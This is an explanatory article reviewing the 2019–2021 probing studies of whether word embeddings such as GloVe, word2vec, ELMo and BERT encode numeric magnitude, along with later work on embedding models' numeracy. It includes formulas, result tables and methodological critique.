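# Number and size information in word embeddings: the probing studies of 2019–2021

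## What did these studies measure, and in which models?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word. The model learns the list, typically a few hundred numbers long, from the words that appear around that word in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "frog" include "toad" and "lizard", according to the Stanford NLP Group's GloVe page. Numerals such as "71" get their vectors the same way. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups in natural language processing (NLP) tested whether those vectors encode the values of numbers, and whether the vectors of ordinary nouns encode the sizes, weights and prices of things. Most of this work concerned word2vec, GloVe, ELMo and BERT.

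In word2vec and GloVe, "71" is a vocabulary entry just as "frog" is, so it is not obvious why any such test should succeed. The entry doesn't record the digits 7 and 1 or place 71 between 70 and 72. The models train only on text, so if the vector for "71" encodes the number's value, that information must come from how people use "71" in writing.

### How word2vec and GloVe learn a vector

Both models produce static embeddings, meaning one fixed vector per word whatever the sentence. GloVe starts by counting. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, went through a corpus of several billion words, tallied how often each word occurs near each other word, and then looked for vectors that reproduce the tallies. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

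$$J = \sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. $X_{ij}$ counts how often word $j$ appears within ten words on either side of word $i$, with a pair $d$ words apart adding $1/d$ to the count. $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $\tilde{w}_j$ is a second vector for word $j$, used when it is the neighbour. The dot multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_j$ are numbers that adjust for how common each word is. The weight $f$ is zero for pairs that never occur together, rises with the count, and stays at 1 for counts of 100 or more, so that very frequent pairs do not dominate. The vector that users download for each word is the sum of its two vectors.

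The formula does not use a number's digits or value. If "70" and "71" appear about equally often near "percent", "degrees" and "aged", the formula sets almost the same targets for both, and training gives them similar vectors.

word2vec reaches a similar end by prediction. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two versions: skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours from the word, and continuous bag-of-words, which predicts the word from its neighbours. The second averages the vectors of the words in a window and takes the dot product of that average with the vector of a candidate word. Training then raises the score of the word that really stood there and lowers the scores of a handful of words drawn at random. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, used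 ten random words for each real one, on corpora of up to 630 billion words. Their paper is the one that the main number-probing study cites for its word2vec vectors. It also describes a variant that adds in vectors for fragments of three to six characters, which would let some of the digits back in, but the probing study files word2vec with the word-level methods.

### When the vocabulary lacks a number

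In word2vec or GloVe, the vector for the number 1847 is the row labelled "1847". Most of the text used to learn that row presumably concerns the year 1847 rather than 1,847 of anything, which matters when a study tries to recover a quantity from the vector.

A word has a vector only if it occurred often enough in the training corpus. For GloVe, Pennington and colleagues kept the 400,000 most frequent words of their six-billion-word corpus. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, dropped every word with fewer than five occurrences. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, counted 19,409 numbers written in digits among GloVe's 400,000 entries, but only 120 written as English words. Only 2,260 numbers appeared in all the ready-made vector sets they compared. Carlson,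 Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe with a larger vocabulary of about 1.29 million entries, but still required a word to occur at least 20 times.

When numbers such as 1847 and 3,000,001 have no row in the embedding table, many systems replace them with a single "unknown word" symbol. They then share one vector, so no test can tell them apart. This was ordinary practice before 2019. In their survey *Representing Numbers in NLP*, Thawani, Pujara and colleagues (2021) describe systems that filtered numbers out of the text before training or replaced them with the unknown-word symbol. Naik and colleagues add that some applications masked numbers.

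In *Numeracy for Language Models*, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) showed that replacing rare numerals with a single "unknown numeral" symbol can hide how poorly a model predicts numbers. They trained language models, which predict the next word of a text, on records from a London heart and lung hospital. Numerals made up 4.3 percent of the running text but over 40 percent of the distinct words, and the vocabulary had room for only 1,000 entries. They measured perplexity, which is the number of sides a fair die would need to be as unpredictable as the model finds the text. A standard model scored about 12 on numerals, which looks excellent, but much of that score came from predicting the "unknown numeral" symbol, which covered many different numerals. When they spread the symbol's probability evenly over all the numerals it stood for, the perplexity rose to about 58,000. A model that could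 also build numerals digit by digit, or assign them probabilities using a smooth curve over the number line, reduced the corrected perplexity to 198.

They also distinguished a number, which has a magnitude, from a numeral, the string of symbols that stands for it. The later work depends on this distinction. They wanted to build a model that predicts numbers better, whereas the studies from 2019 on examined the vectors in finished models without changing the models.

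### Characters and word pieces

ELMo and BERT can produce a vector for any number, because both can build one from parts of a word. Both are also contextual encoders, so the vector they give a word depends on the sentence. For example, 1847 gets different vectors in "in 1847" and "1847 sheep."

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes how ELMo builds a word's vector from its characters. Given "1847", the model first assigns each character a small vector, then slides 2,048 filters along the string. Each filter detects patterns of a fixed width, between one and seven characters, so one may respond strongly to "18" while another covers the whole numeral. The model keeps only the strongest response of each filter, passes the 2,048 results through two more layers, and compresses them to 512 numbers. The resulting vector does not yet depend on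 the rest of the sentence. Two further layers then process the sentence in both directions and adjust the vector to its context.

In a second paper, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, the same group (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) found that the model's bottom layer, which is built from characters, captures a word's form but very little of its meaning. This limitation may matter less for numerals than for most words, because a numeral's digits and their order fully determine its value.

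BERT, which Google released in 2018, splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000 whole words and fragments. It keeps frequent words whole and builds the others from fragments. It treats numerals the same way, and the splits need not line up with hundreds or tens. Thawani and colleagues note that such a scheme might split 1234 into 12 and 34, 123 and 4, or 1 and 234. Similarly, 1847 might stay whole or become 18 and 47, while 1848 might be split at a different point. Each piece has its own starting vector, which BERT's later layers mix with those of the other pieces in the sentence. A split number therefore enters BERT as several vectors, and BERT does not merge them into one by default.

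In the main probing study, *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave these models numbers without a surrounding sentence. They acknowledge that a model built for sentences may behave oddly on such input. They also tested ELMo's vector from just after the character filters, before the model adds context, and found little difference.

### What a probe does

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from fixed vectors. If it succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, the vectors must contain information correlated with that property. Wallace and colleagues began using probes after a question-answering model did better on number questions than they expected. One of their probes was a linear model that used GloVe vectors for the integers from 0 to 999.

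They look up the 1,000 vectors and shuffle them. Eighty percent, or 800, go into a training set, and the other 200 wait. On the 800 they fit a linear regression,

$$\hat{v} = a \cdot x + c$$

where $x$ is the number's vector of 300 coordinates, $a$ is a list of 300 weights, $c$ is a constant and $\hat{v}$ is the predicted value. For the vector of "71" the target is 71.0. Fitting chooses $a$ and $c$ so that the squared errors on the training numbers are as small as possible, and it leaves GloVe's own coordinates alone (hence "frozen" vectors). With 300 weights to adjust and only 800 examples, a fair fit to the training numbers proves little, so the score comes from the 200 that waited. Wallace and colleagues average over five different shuffles and use the same shuffles for every kind of vector.

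The score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i - \hat{v}_i)^2}$$

with $N$ the number of held-out numbers, $v_i$ the true value of the $i$-th and $\hat{v}_i$ the prediction. It gives the typical size of a miss in the units of the target, though the squaring makes a few large misses count heavily. For GloVe it came to 23.27. For random vectors, which hold no information about anything, it was 275.41. A probe that answered 499.5 every time would score about 289, so the random vectors were barely better than no vectors at all.

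An RMSE means little without its range. A miss of 23 is small between 0 and 999 and hopeless between 0 and 50. R² removes the units by comparing the probe with that constant guess:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat{v}_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than the mean scores 0, and on held-out data a bad one can fall below 0. GloVe's 23.27 corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.99. Naik and colleagues report R² and Wallace and colleagues report RMSE, so their figures do not compare directly.

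Wallace and colleagues also trained a three-layer neural network on the same task, and their headline figures come from that network. A network can combine the coordinates in ways that a weighted sum cannot, so its success is weaker evidence that the vector encodes the value in a simple form. They also tested whether probes could use the vectors to pick the largest of five numbers and to predict the sum of two. In the addition task, the probe has to use the two values without ever being given them.

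All the tests so far involve interpolation, meaning that the held-out numbers lie inside the range of the training numbers. This is easier than it may sound, because with a random 80/20 split, about 96 percent of the held-out numbers have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A probe tested on 71, for example, has almost certainly trained on 70 or 72. Extrapolation tests the probe on numbers outside its training range. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained probes on integers between −500 and 500, then tested them on integers from −2,000 to 2,000. To predict 1847 correctly, a probe would need to have learned a rule that still holds far outside its training range.

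### Exact and approximate, bare numbers and quantities

Papers in this period used "numeracy" for quite different skills, of which reading a value off a vector was only one. A survey by Thawani and colleagues separated tasks that need an exact answer from those where a close answer is still useful. It also separated tasks with bare numbers, which it calls abstract, from tasks with numbers attached to things or units, which it calls grounded.

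| | Bare numbers | Numbers with things or units |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Arithmetic: 2 + 3 = 5 | Word problems: 2 balls + 3 balls = 5 balls. Facts: birds have two legs |
| Approximate | Decoding: "2" is 2.0. Comparison: "2" is less than "5" | Measurement: dogs weigh 50 lbs. Predicting the numbers in running text |

The survey calls decoding "numeration". Naik and colleagues use "numeration" to mean the link between two ways of writing the same number, such as "3" and "three". Their sense is more useful, because the survey's sense already has a name, "decoding".

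Most of the probing of 2019 to 2021 belongs in the bottom row. The GloVe probe above, for example, has a typical error of 23, so it will seldom predict the right integer, but it clearly separates 100 from 900. That is an achievement for vectors learned from neighbouring words, but it is no use for the number of legs on a bird, where an answer of three is wrong.

Questions about objects belong in the bottom right cell. In scalar probing, a probe predicts an object's weight, length or price from the vector of its name, such as "dog", with no numeral in the input. Thawani and colleagues expect tasks with bare numbers to be good early tests for tasks with real quantities, but they give little support for this. They cite a model that answered questions about texts better after training on arithmetic, and the hope that vectors built to preserve magnitude would bring similar gains. Neither shows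 that a model with an accurate vector for "50" also has a vector for "dog" from which a probe could predict a weight of 50 pounds.

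## Do numbers of similar size have similar word vectors?

Researchers can look for number values in word vectors without training a probe, by checking whether numbers that are close in value have similar vectors. Naik and colleagues presented such a test at the ACL conference in July 2019. One reason they gave was that a system reading a headline about global warming exceeding 1.5 °C should be able to tell 1.5 from 100. They also cited an earlier study that traced up to 29 percent of contradictions in Wikipedia and Google News to mismatched numbers.

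### Three tests of increasing strictness

Each test starts with a number, say 3, and the number closest to it in value, here 4. The vectors pass if 3 is more similar to 4 than to some rival. The three versions of the test differ only in the rival:

- Broad: the rival is the number furthest from 3, such as 1,000,000.
- Strict: the rival is the second-closest number, 5.
- One-vs-all: 4 has to beat every other number in the set.

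The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

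Naik and colleagues ran one test of each kind for each of the 2,260 numbers that appeared in all their ready-made vector sets. Besides GloVe and skip-gram, they tested fastText, which extends skip-gram by also learning vectors for fragments of words. For most of the sets, the table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Vectors | Broad | Strict | One-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.3 | 49.8 | 0.04 |
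| GloVe, 6 billion words, 50 coordinates | 82.5 | 55.6 | 7.7 |
| GloVe, 6 billion words, 300 coordinates | 84.0 | 62.9 | 18.4 |
| GloVe, 42 billion words, 300 coordinates | 91.9 | 55.6 | 5.2 |
| GloVe, 840 billion words, 300 coordinates | 88.5 | 55.4 | 11.1 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 96.2 | 60.0 | 13.9 |
| fastText, web pages | 85.4 | 53.9 | 7.8 |
| Skip-gram, five-word window | 96.4 | 55.4 | 8.9 |
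| Skip-gram, grammatical neighbours | 94.6 | 52.0 | 3.3 |

Every set does well on the broad test and poorly on the other two. Skip-gram with a five-word window almost always puts 3 closer to 4 than to a huge number, but it is right only 55 percent of the time when the choice is between 4 and 5. With 2,260 tests, chance alone moves a score by about one percentage point, so most of the strict scores are above 50 percent by more than chance would explain, though not by much. In the best GloVe set, about 416 of the 2,260 numbers have the right nearest neighbour, compared with one for random vectors.

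Training on more text did not consistently improve the scores. GloVe's best strict and one-vs-all scores came from its smallest corpus, and among the vectors trained on that corpus, both scores rose with the number of dimensions.

The one-vs-all test is harsher than it looks because its definition doesn't exclude ties. The paper counts 2 and 4 as equally far from 3 and drops triples such as (3, 2, 4), but the one-vs-all test, as defined, still requires the vector for 4 to be closer to the vector for 3 than the vector for 2 is. Vectors that mirrored the number line perfectly would tie at every number with a neighbour on both sides, and might fail about half of those tests. The best score from real embeddings, 18.4 percent, is still well below what such vectors might achieve.

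The broad test has the opposite weakness. For any number in the lower half of the range, the furthest number is always the largest in the set. Many of the 2,260 broad tests therefore probably use that number as the furthest one, and if its vector lies apart from the rest, the score will be high even when the other numbers are poorly ordered. Naik and colleagues repeated the tests with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the ends of two vectors, and describe the results as similar. Most are, but the broad score of the 42-billion-word GloVe set drops from 91.9 to 55.1 percent, which hints at this weakness.

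Naik and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture magnitude approximately but not precisely. The lack of precision is well supported, but the broad test only weakly supports the claim that the vectors capture approximate magnitude, because the design includes no intermediate comparisons, such as whether 3 is nearer to 10 than to 50.

### Predicting a number from its neighbours

To cover that middle ground, they split the 2,260 numbers 80/20 into training and test sets and predicted each test number's value from the values of the training numbers with the nearest vectors. This method, k-nearest-neighbour regression, fits no weights. It works only if numbers with nearby vectors also have similar values.

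For the ready-made vectors, R² ranged from 0.41 for skip-gram with grammatical neighbours to 0.83 for the 840-billion-word GloVe set. Skip-gram with a five-word window reached 0.76. These scores are better evidence of approximate magnitude than the broad test provides, because they draw on many neighbours instead of one extreme number. They also show how vectors can fail the one-vs-all test and still be informative. If the nearest neighbours of 71 are 68 and 75, the test counts a failure, but their average, 71.5, is close to 71.

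The ranking of the models is less reliable. The GloVe set that did best on the strict test scores only 0.62 here, below its 100-coordinate version (0.75). The test set has only about 450 numbers, and if their values span several orders of magnitude, R² depends mostly on the few largest.

The paper is much more pessimistic in tone than Wallace and colleagues, who reported two months later that GloVe and word2vec encode magnitude accurately up to 1,000. The findings are compatible, because a trained probe can pick out the directions in the vectors that track value, while cosine similarity also reflects everything else the vectors encode. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in vectors for bare numbers from the main embedding models of OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. A linear model recovered positive decimals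 with an R² of at least 0.95, but the direction in which those vectors varied most accounted for no more than 40 percent of their variation.

### "3" and "three"

The same three tests can check numeration. In the broad version, "3" must be more similar to "three" than to "billion". In the strict version, it must be more similar to "three" than to "four", and in the one-vs-all version, more similar to "three" than to any other number word. Few number words appeared in all the vector sets, so Naik and colleagues built between 109 and 572 separate tests for each set.

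The results were mostly at chance. No set passed more than 2 percent of the one-vs-all tests, and three of the four GloVe sets trained on six billion words passed one of 117. Strict scores ranged from 48 to 59 percent. The highest, for GloVe with 300 coordinates, comes from 117 tests, few enough that luck alone can easily move a score by five points or more.

GloVe did better on the broad test, scoring 79 to 89 percent for the six-billion-word sets and 82 percent for the largest, but the 42-billion-word set passed only 10 percent. Skip-gram with a five-word window passed 14 percent. These low scores are not due to chance, because in those sets "3" is reliably closer to the distant word than to "three". The shared rival is a likely reason. If nearly every test uses "billion" or some other extreme word as the rival, one oddly placed vector can make the whole score very high or very low. GloVe's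 good scores could have the same cause, and the strict test, where the rival changes with the number, gives little sign that any of these models links the two notations.

This is arguably a worse fault than the imprecision about magnitude for a program that uses these vectors. A writer may write the same quantity as "5" in one sentence and "five" in the next, and the program can't tell from the similarity of the vectors that the two are equal.

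### The resemblance to human judgement

People are slower to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, so 8 and 9 take longer than 2 and 9. Psychologists have known of this distance effect since 1967. The word vectors show a similar pattern, separating distant numbers more reliably than close ones. Naik and colleagues point out the parallel in a footnote and warn against reading much into it. They think the pattern in the vectors probably comes from the different contexts in which small and very large numbers appear.

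In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) tested six models, including BERT and GPT-2. They assumed that the more similar two numbers' vectors are, the longer a person would need to tell the numbers apart. For the numbers 1 to 9, they averaged the cosine similarities of all pairs one apart, then all pairs two apart, and so on, and fitted a straight line to these averages. The average R² was 0.95.

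That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because averaging leaves only eight points to fit and hides how much the pairs at each distance differ. The point for a distance of eight comes from a single pair, 1 and 9. When Shah and colleagues arranged the nine numbers along a line according to their similarities, the positions correlated at only 0.56 on average with the compressed scale that psychologists attribute to people, with 2 and 9 furthest out of place. The models also showed a strong size effect (similarity rising as the numbers being compared get larger) for digits but not for number words, which they take as a sign that numeration was still incomplete. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (February 2026) makes a less qualified claim, that large language models' non-contextual embeddings show the distance, size and ratio effects.

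Shah and colleagues hypothesize that a number line is latent in the statistics of language and that a model can learn it from text. They do not argue that the models process numbers as people do. Naik and colleagues suspected something quite similar but interpreted it less hopefully.

### Numbers that look alike

Unlike the numbers from 1 to 9, longer numbers can share digits, which can make them seem similar to a model whatever their size. GloVe did not have this problem because its training ignores spelling. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six large language models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They then predicted the ratings from two distances: the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the edit distance, which is the number of characters one must change, add or delete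 to turn one string into the other. For example, 100 and 200 are only one edit apart. Together the two distances explained 73 percent of the variation in the ratings. The logarithmic difference alone explained 61 percent, and edit distance alone 21 percent. Telling the models explicitly that the inputs were integers reduced the share for edit distance to 16 percent.

Those are answers to a prompt, and a model's answers need not match the cosines of its vectors. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (September 2026) compared the vectors directly. It ranked pairs of numbers by the similarity of their embeddings and checked how well the ranking agreed with numeric closeness and with edit distance, measured both in characters and in the pieces each model splits its input into. Agreement was low overall. Only five models had rankings that agreed better with numeric closeness than with either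 kind of edit distance. In the rest, sharing a string of digits often affected similarity more than being close in value.

### Numbers inside sentences

Search engines and many chatbots now use text embedding models, which turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector, to find the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. A number is then only a small part of what the vector represents. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested thirteen such models on financial questions. They started with real questions that contained one number and a "greater than" or "less than" condition, such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. A language model then wrote versions with the condition reversed, and two answers to each question that differed only in the number, here 220 and 180. An embedding model succeeds if the question's vector is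 more similar to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong answer's.

Guessing would get half of the 1,000 questions right. The models averaged 54 percent across eighteen ways of writing the numbers. Those built on large language models averaged 56 percent, and the smaller BERT-like ones averaged 51 percent. On the original questions, which used whole numbers from 1 to 999, the best model got 53.7 percent.

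A low score on this test means something different from a low score on Naik and colleagues' test. In the example, 220 and 180 are equally far from 200, so vectors that mirrored the number line exactly would make the two answers equally similar to the question, and a model with such vectors would score 50 percent. A model can do better only if its vector for "above 200" is shifted towards larger numbers and its vector for "below 200" towards smaller ones. The study therefore shows that cosine similarity hardly reflects the comparison, but it does not show that the value is missing from the vector.

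The results by question type support this reading. The models got about 59 percent of the "above" questions right and about 44 percent of the "below" questions. A model that ignored the condition and picked the larger number 59 percent of the time would score 59 and 41 percent. Most of the models' apparent skill at "above" questions is probably a mild tendency to pick larger numbers.

The way a number is written mattered more than the choice of model in many cases:

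| Format | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One digit after the decimal point | 0.8 | 61.6 |
| Percentage | 8% | 59.7 |
| Single digit | 8 | 55.9 |
| Two digits | 77 | 52.5 |
| Three digits | 719 | 50.6 |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0 |
| One digit followed by three zeros | 8000 | 50.5 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the number of significant figures and partly to the splitting of long numbers into pieces. Neither explanation is complete. The models perform at chance on 8000, even though it has only one significant figure, like 0.8. Spelling the numbers out mostly avoids rare pieces, but it raised accuracy only slightly for most models.

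They also tested for blurring directly. They wrote 1,000 sentences about a shareholder's stake that were identical except for the number, which ran from 1 to 1,000, and embedded them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger models. The cosine similarities between sentences with adjacent numbers clustered near 1, while those between the bare numbers were more spread out. Some of this similarity is appropriate, because a stake of 500 is nearly the same as a stake of 501. Comparing 5 with 500 would have been more informative. Still, the wording evidently accounts for most of the vector, and small numeric differences have little effect on the similarity. Shortening the questions to "Which number is above 200?" raised the best models to about 57 percent, though most of the BERT-like models did no better than before.

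The published version of *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) added tests with 10 and 100 candidate answers. Using more candidates did not change the result, and the best model's precision was about 53 percent.

Standard embedding models still distinguish poorly between sentences with different numbers, but targeted training can help. In *NumColBERT*, Fujimaki and Kato (2026) worked with ColBERT, a retrieval model that keeps a separate vector for each word piece instead of one per sentence. On financial searches with numeric conditions, standard ColBERT scored 0.30 on a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary further training on such searches raised the score to 0.50. It reached 0.59 when they also gave numbers in the query more weight and trained the vectors to bring queries closer to documents with suitable quantities.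 For this last step, defining "suitable" by the unit alone worked at least as well as defining it by the value, so some of the gain may come from telling dollars from percentages rather than 2,000 from 20,000.

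## Can a probe read a number's value from its vector?

A trained probe, unlike cosine similarity, can ignore coordinates that have nothing to do with a number's size. Wallace and colleagues turned to probes because of NAQANet, a question-answering model that was then the best on a set of reading questions called DROP. It scored 49 out of 100 on all the questions but 89 on those about which of two things is larger. A guess between two options is right half the time, which explains part of the gap but not a score as high as 89. NAQANet had no component for handling magnitude. It received each number as a GloVe vector joined to the output of a small network that read the characters, so any information about a number's size had to come from one of those two.

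### The three tasks

In the decoding task, a linear regression or a three-layer network predicts a number's value from its vector. For all three tasks, Wallace and colleagues split the numbers 80/20 into training and test sets and averaged their results over five random shuffles.

In the addition task, a three-layer network receives the concatenated vectors of two numbers and predicts their sum. The numbers are split into training and test sets before being paired, so no number in a test pair appears in a training pair. The 800 training numbers between 0 and 999 form several hundred thousand pairs, and a random tenth of these are used.

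The third task is to find the largest of five numbers. An LSTM takes in the five vectors and assigns a probability to each of the five positions. This kind of network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. Five numbers drawn at random from the whole range were too far apart to make the test difficult, so Wallace and colleagues drew one integer, added small random amounts to it, and rounded the results to the nearest numbers in the training or test set. For 0 to 999, the stated variance is 10, so a typical number is about 3 away from the starting integer before rounding. They made 100,000 training lists and 10,000 test lists. Only one integer in five belongs to the test set, so rounding must often have put the same number into a list twice, and they don't explain how they handled ties.

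### Results for GloVe and word2vec

The table gives the average over the five shuffles, with the three-layer network as the decoding probe. Decoding and addition scores are RMSE, so lower is better. List-maximum scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Vectors | 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Random | 29.86 | 292.88 | 2,882.62 |
| | word2vec | 2.34 | 18.77 | 333.47 |
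| | GloVe | 2.23 | 13.77 | 174.21 |
| Addition | Random | 42.03 | 410.33 | 4,389.39 |
| | word2vec | 0.75 | 21.23 | 210.07 |
| | GloVe | 0.80 | 16.51 | 180.31 |
| List maximum | Random | 16 | 23 | 21 |
| | word2vec | 90 | 78 | 71 |
| | GloVe | 90 | 78 | 72 |

The random-vector scores are what a probe gets by ignoring its input and always guessing the mean. If the values are spread evenly from 0 to $R$ and the probe always answers $R/2$, its mean squared error is

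$$\frac{1}{R}\int_0^R \left(v - \frac{R}{2}\right)^2 dv = \frac{R^2}{12}$$

and its RMSE is $R/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.289 times the range. That gives 289 for a range of 1,000 and 2,887 for a range of 10,000. In the addition task the variances of the two numbers add up, so the same strategy scores about $\sqrt{2} \times 289 = 408$ on the middle range, very close to the 410 in the table.

The random-vector baseline also shows that having 70 or 72 in the training set is not enough for a probe to predict a held-out 71. With random vectors, the probe is trained on the same neighbouring numbers, but they don't improve its predictions. A neighbour helps only if its vector has something in common with the vector for 71.

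GloVe's error of 13.77 is about 1.4 percent of the range, and word2vec's error of 18.77 is about 1.9 percent. For numbers between 0 and 9,999, the errors are 1.7 percent for GloVe and 3.3 percent for word2vec. All four results correspond to an R² between 0.98 and 1.

GloVe's lead over word2vec is less certain on the middle range than on the largest. On the middle range, their average scores are only 5 apart, and the standard deviations across the five shuffles were 3.23 for GloVe and 4.40 for word2vec. On the largest range, the gap is much bigger than the spread. In the notes to their published code, Wallace and colleagues warn that single runs vary a good deal, and they recommend tuning the probe a little for each kind of vector. A simplified version of the code gives somewhat different figures but the same trends.

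The addition scores suggest that the decoding scores understate what the vectors contain. If a network added two numbers by decoding each one and summing the results, and the two errors were independent, the error of the sum would be $\sqrt{2}$ times the error for one number. For word2vec on the largest range, that would be about 472, but the network's actual error was 210, less than the error for decoding a single number. Both tasks use the same vectors, so the decoding probe evidently failed to extract information that the addition probe extracted. One likely reason is that each training number appears in many pairs, so the addition network trains on it far more often.

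The label "word2vec" is a little misleading here. The study cites a later release by Mikolov and colleagues, made with the fastText software and the continuous bag-of-words method. Its vectors therefore differ from both the original 2013 word2vec vectors and the skip-gram sets in the similarity tests. Wallace and colleagues don't specify which file they used. If it was the variant with character fragments, 1847 and 1848 would share the fragment "184". But GloVe doesn't use spelling and still did better on decoding, so the main result doesn't depend on the choice of file.

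### How far a weighted sum gets

Linear regression, which can only take a weighted sum of the coordinates, did nearly as well as the three-layer network on small ranges. These are its errors (RMSE) for random vectors and all four pre-trained models:

| Range | Random | word2vec | GloVe | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 13.86 | 4.15 | 3.21 | 1.20 | 3.23 |
| −50 to 50 | 29.46 | 8.93 | 5.76 | 2.89 | 7.86 |
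| 0 to 999 | 275.41 | 29.04 | 23.27 | 21.53 | 64.42 |

The middle row is hard to interpret for the static vectors. Wallace and colleagues write that they did not test word2vec and GloVe on negative numbers, because the vocabularies lack them, yet they report scores for both.

The range from 0 to 50 provides only about 41 training numbers, and the regression has 300 weights, so it can fit those numbers perfectly even with random vectors. On the held-out numbers, random vectors do about as well as guessing the mean, which would give a typical error of 14.7, while GloVe's typical error is 3.

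For numbers from 0 to 999, the regression explains about 99 percent of the variance in value for word2vec, GloVe and ELMo, and about 95 percent for BERT. The network cuts GloVe's error from 23.27 to 13.77 and BERT's from 64.42 to 29.00, so the regression's weighted sum misses some of the information about value, although it captures most of it for GloVe.

Wallace and colleagues describe this as a linear subspace capturing magnitude. The subspace is a line in the 300-dimensional space of the vectors, and the regression's 300 weights define its direction. Projecting every number's vector onto this line puts the numbers roughly in order of size, with roughly even spacing. The line can run diagonally across all 300 coordinates, so no single coordinate needs to contain the value. The vectors don't have to lie near the line, and two numbers that are next to each other on it can be far apart in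 the other 299 dimensions.

### When the vector is the number itself

As one baseline, Wallace and colleagues replaced the word vector with a single coordinate containing the number, so that 75 became [75]. Oddly, the probe did badly on large ranges, even though it only had to copy its input. The researchers tried networks with as few as ten hidden units, a different activation function, and values rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Using the base-10 logarithm of the number worked better than using the raw value, and they report the scores from that version.

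With the logarithm as input, the decoding error was 1.20 on the smallest range, 11.23 on the middle one and 275.50 on the largest. The last figure is worse than GloVe's 174.21, even though raising 10 to the power of the input recovers the number exactly. The standard deviation across shuffles was 135.59, so some training runs went much better than others. Wallace and colleagues suspect that large, widely spread inputs make training difficult.

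The vector contains the value in full, so the failure here comes from the probe and its training. A high error in any of these experiments could have the same cause, so failing to extract the value with one probe, trained in one way, is not enough to show that the value is absent.

A second way of encoding the bare number makes the point more sharply. In *Methods for Numeracy-Preserving Word Embeddings*, Sundararaman, Si and colleagues (2020) turned each number into an angle. If the range runs from $a$ to $b$, the number $v$ gets the angle

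$$\theta = \pi\,\frac{v - a}{b - a}$$

so the smallest number sits at 0 degrees and the largest at 180. The simplest version stores the cosine and sine of the angle. The version they tested, called DICE, spreads sines and cosines of the angle over all the coordinates of a longer vector. Like the logarithm, a DICE vector contains only the number, and no text is involved in making it. On the same decoding task from 0 to 9,999, its error was 3.16, almost 90 times smaller than the logarithm's.

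Sundararaman and colleagues think that networks learn to rotate and scale a vector more easily than to copy a number. They did not test that explanation separately, and DICE also gives the network many more coordinates. Whatever the reason, the two encodings get very different scores even though they carry the same information. Thawani and colleagues took the failed baseline as a sign that training on continuous values over a large range is practically infeasible. That conclusion looks too broad, given how well DICE did.

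Probes have underestimated more recent models too. Linear probes on large language models had recovered numbers only roughly, and some readers concluded that the models' number vectors were imprecise. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They probed the input vectors for 0 to 999 from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, where each of these numbers is a single vocabulary entry, as in GloVe. They counted only the exact integer as correct, a stricter standard than Wallace and colleagues had used.

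The best probe is designed for vectors that follow a wave-like pattern. A formula gives each integer a fixed list of sines and cosines at different frequencies. The probe learns to compress a number's vector to 100 coordinates and match it against these lists, then picks the integer whose list fits best. Because the formula covers every integer, the probe can identify numbers that were missing from its training set. It beat the linear probe in every model and recovered nearly all the numbers in almost every one. It scored zero on random vectors and on real vectors assigned to the wrong numbers.

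The one exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose vectors hardly follow the wave pattern. The probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions wrong, so its number vectors must contain precise information in some other form. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the comparison to numbers inside ordinary sentences and to every layer of six models. The wave-based probe was slightly less accurate at some layers, but it was not systematically worse than the alternatives in any model.

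### Why cosine misses what regression finds

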